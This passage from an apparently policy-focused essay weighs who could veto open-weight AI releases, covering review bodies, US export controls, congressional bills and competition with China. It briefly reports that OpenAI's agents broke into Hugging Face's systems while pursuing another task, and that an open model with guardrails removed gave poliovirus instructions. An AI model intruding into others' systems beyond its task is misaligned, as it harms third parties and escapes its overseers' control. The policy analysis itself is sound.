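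By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack that anyone had publicly linked to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that he thought this weakened the case for a ban. The lack of known attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

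### Who could hold the veto?

The developer alone decides on most releases. Z.ai's delay shows that a developer will sometimes hold a model back voluntarily, but Z.ai also decided for itself that two weeks of testing was enough. An independent review body, a process involving many groups, or a government could hold an outside veto. Any of them would have trouble controlling developers in other countries and copies that are already public, and some reviewers might serve a competitor's interests.

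| Who decides | Developers in other countries | Copies already public | Capture by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Each decides for itself, so the least cautious determines what is available | Can delete only its own page | Rivals have no vote, but the developer judges its own product |
| An independent review body | Covers only those who agree to it | Can warn users | Depends on who pays for it and who sits on it |
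| A process involving many groups | Can include people from several countries, but can't compel developers | Can warn users | Rivals can fill some seats, though controlling all of them is harder |
| A government | Covers developers, hosts and users within its reach | Can order hubs and hosts to remove a model, but can't reach most private copies | Companies can lobby officials |

Developers could give an independent review body a veto by contract, without a new law. METR had no such veto over gpt-oss. Most developers have little reason to sign, because a rival that doesn't sign can publish sooner. A model hub could change this by refusing to list highly capable models that had not passed review. This would also affect Chinese laboratories, which publish on American hubs too, although they could move to another site and lose some visibility.

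Capture is a harder problem, because the people who know most about testing models often work for companies that make them. For example, Z.ai could reasonably object if Anthropic's researchers had a vote on the release of GLM-5.3, even though the measurements in Anthropic's report on the model may be sound and CAISI had published its own concerns about the model's hacking ability twelve days earlier. The review body could accept evidence from competitors but keep them off the panel that decides. It could also publish its thresholds in advance, give written reasons and work to a deadline, so that a rival could not stop a release simply by delaying the review.

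Elizabeth Seger and colleagues point out in *Democratising AI* (2023) that people use "democratising" AI to mean at least four things: letting more people use it, letting more people help develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing decisions about how society governs it. These aims can conflict. When Meta publishes a model's weights, millions more people can use it, but one company has made a decision that nobody can reverse and that affects people who had no say. Zuckerberg is therefore right that open models spread the power to use AI, but his argument is much weaker when applied to control over it.

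Sharing the decision could sometimes lead to more releases, because a group that included hospitals, small businesses and speakers of neglected languages might want a company to publish a model it would rather keep private. One way to share the decision is through a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and then deliberate. Assemblies are better suited to general questions, such as how much risk to accept in return for wider access, than to urgent decisions about a particular model. Those decisions would also require members to see test results that could help an attacker if they leaked. It would be more practical for a broad group to set the thresholds for release and a small technical panel to apply them.

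### What the US government can already do

Officials have already taken two models off the market, but both were closed. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department acted through a secret letter, and lawyers still disagree about whether answering a foreign national's prompt counts as an export, according to the Harvard Law Review.

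The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. If the department had sent the same letter to Meta about Muse Spark Open after its release, Meta could have done little more than delete the model's page.

The administration has since prepared an officially voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) reports that the government has not published the framework and that in October it was still unclear which models it covers. Conner calls the process a de facto licensing system. American companies' open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). If so, the process leaves out the releases that officials are least able to correct later.

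Reviewers can test an open model by removing its safeguards and measuring what it can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAISI has already examined closed models in this way. Such tests address one defence of the exemption, which is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them within minutes. An article in Tech Policy Press gives an example in which a researcher asked an open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and got an answer. The government still has no published rule linking test results to consequences, as another article in Tech Policy Press points out.

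### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would give officials clearer powers. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones (*The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer, 2026). States could keep stronger laws. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

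| Proposal | What it adds | What that would probably mean for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Officials decide before anyone has a copy |
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | A block helps only if officials test the model in time, and developers may not know what would fail |
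| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could raise the alarm before publication |

A regulator can shut down a hosted model if problems appear after launch, but it can stop an open model only before the weights are released. The MONITOR Act suits open models best, because a developer would have to wait for an answer before releasing one. It could also do the most damage to a small project if officials were slow or defined "advanced" too broadly.

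The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would suit cases where an agent breaks into a stranger's system while trying to do something else, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. It would be less useful against a fraudster whose model does exactly what he asks. Putting evaluators inside companies would also have no obvious equivalent in a project like BigScience, which had volunteers from hundreds of organisations. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, more than twice the gap of four to seven months that AISI reported in July.

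All three would be weak against developers abroad. An American regulator could punish a hub or a cloud host for offering a forbidden Chinese model, if Congress gave it that power, but it could not stop Z.ai from publishing one in China. None of the three could retrieve GLM-5.3 from the people who have it. A public regulator has a safeguard against capture that a private panel lacks, because it has to answer to courts and Congress. But Uren cites one anonymous source close to the administration who claims that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open models every few months, and they could also lobby a regulator with the power to block releases.

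American courts might also limit these powers. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. That would probably mean quick decisions, clear criteria and a right to appeal, which would also protect developers against capture.

### What would a ban or an export control reach?

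*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) starts by examining what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty (a country's ability to control the technology it depends on). The answers depend on who the ban would apply to.

A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would be the easiest to enforce, because businesses have auditors and lawyers. It would affect almost no criminals, and it would have left Hugging Face without the model it used to investigate July's attack. A ban on hosting would reach further, but mainly for the largest models. A ban on publication would prevent new American releases but not Chinese ones. Governments elsewhere would then have to choose between Chinese open models, American closed models that Washington can switch off, as it did in June, and projects of their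 own such as Apertus.

Export controls have a similar gap. The United States created a licensing rule for the weights of advanced closed models in 2025, but left out open weights. An article in Tech Policy Press explains that nobody can contain a model's distribution once it is public, and that the government is not currently enforcing the rule. The government could require a licence before publication, but developers can't check the nationality of everyone who downloads a public file, so this requirement would in effect end open release. It would also do little about misuse inside the United States, as Just Security points out.

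Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the clearest candidate because they are physical goods that a government can count and stop at a border. Restricting them may delay the training of the next dangerous model wherever its developer is based, but it does nothing about dangerous models that already exist, and it restricts laboratories whether or not they test carefully.

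### Would restriction leave the field to China?

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) makes this its main argument against an American ban. Businesses and researchers around the world want models that are cheap, private and easy to adapt, and closed American models can't meet all of those needs. If American developers stopped publishing open models, users would turn to Chinese ones, some of which have weaker safeguards. The United States would also lose influence in negotiations, because China could dismiss proposed limits on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

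Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and to favour such models in its purchasing. He also suggests that closed laboratories sell open ones the right to train on their outputs.

The argument is strong against banning all open models but weaker against a veto over the few most dangerous, because American developers could still compete with everything else. An American model that gave real help with a biological weapon would still be dangerous if a Chinese one were also available, and it too could not be recalled once released. Hedlin's own plan would need officials to judge whether a model was safe enough to earn the money. They would be withholding a payment rather than permission to release, but they would need much the same tests as officials with a veto.

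China may not always allow open release. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not settled how to balance openness and control. Uren notes reports that Beijing is considering export restrictions on China's open models, and doubts that it will tolerate easily misused ones for long.

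Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because an engineered pandemic would threaten it too. Cooperation on hacking would be harder because the American and Chinese governments hack each other. Until they agree, an American veto could delay the open release of a dangerous ability only if an American developer would otherwise have been the first to release it.
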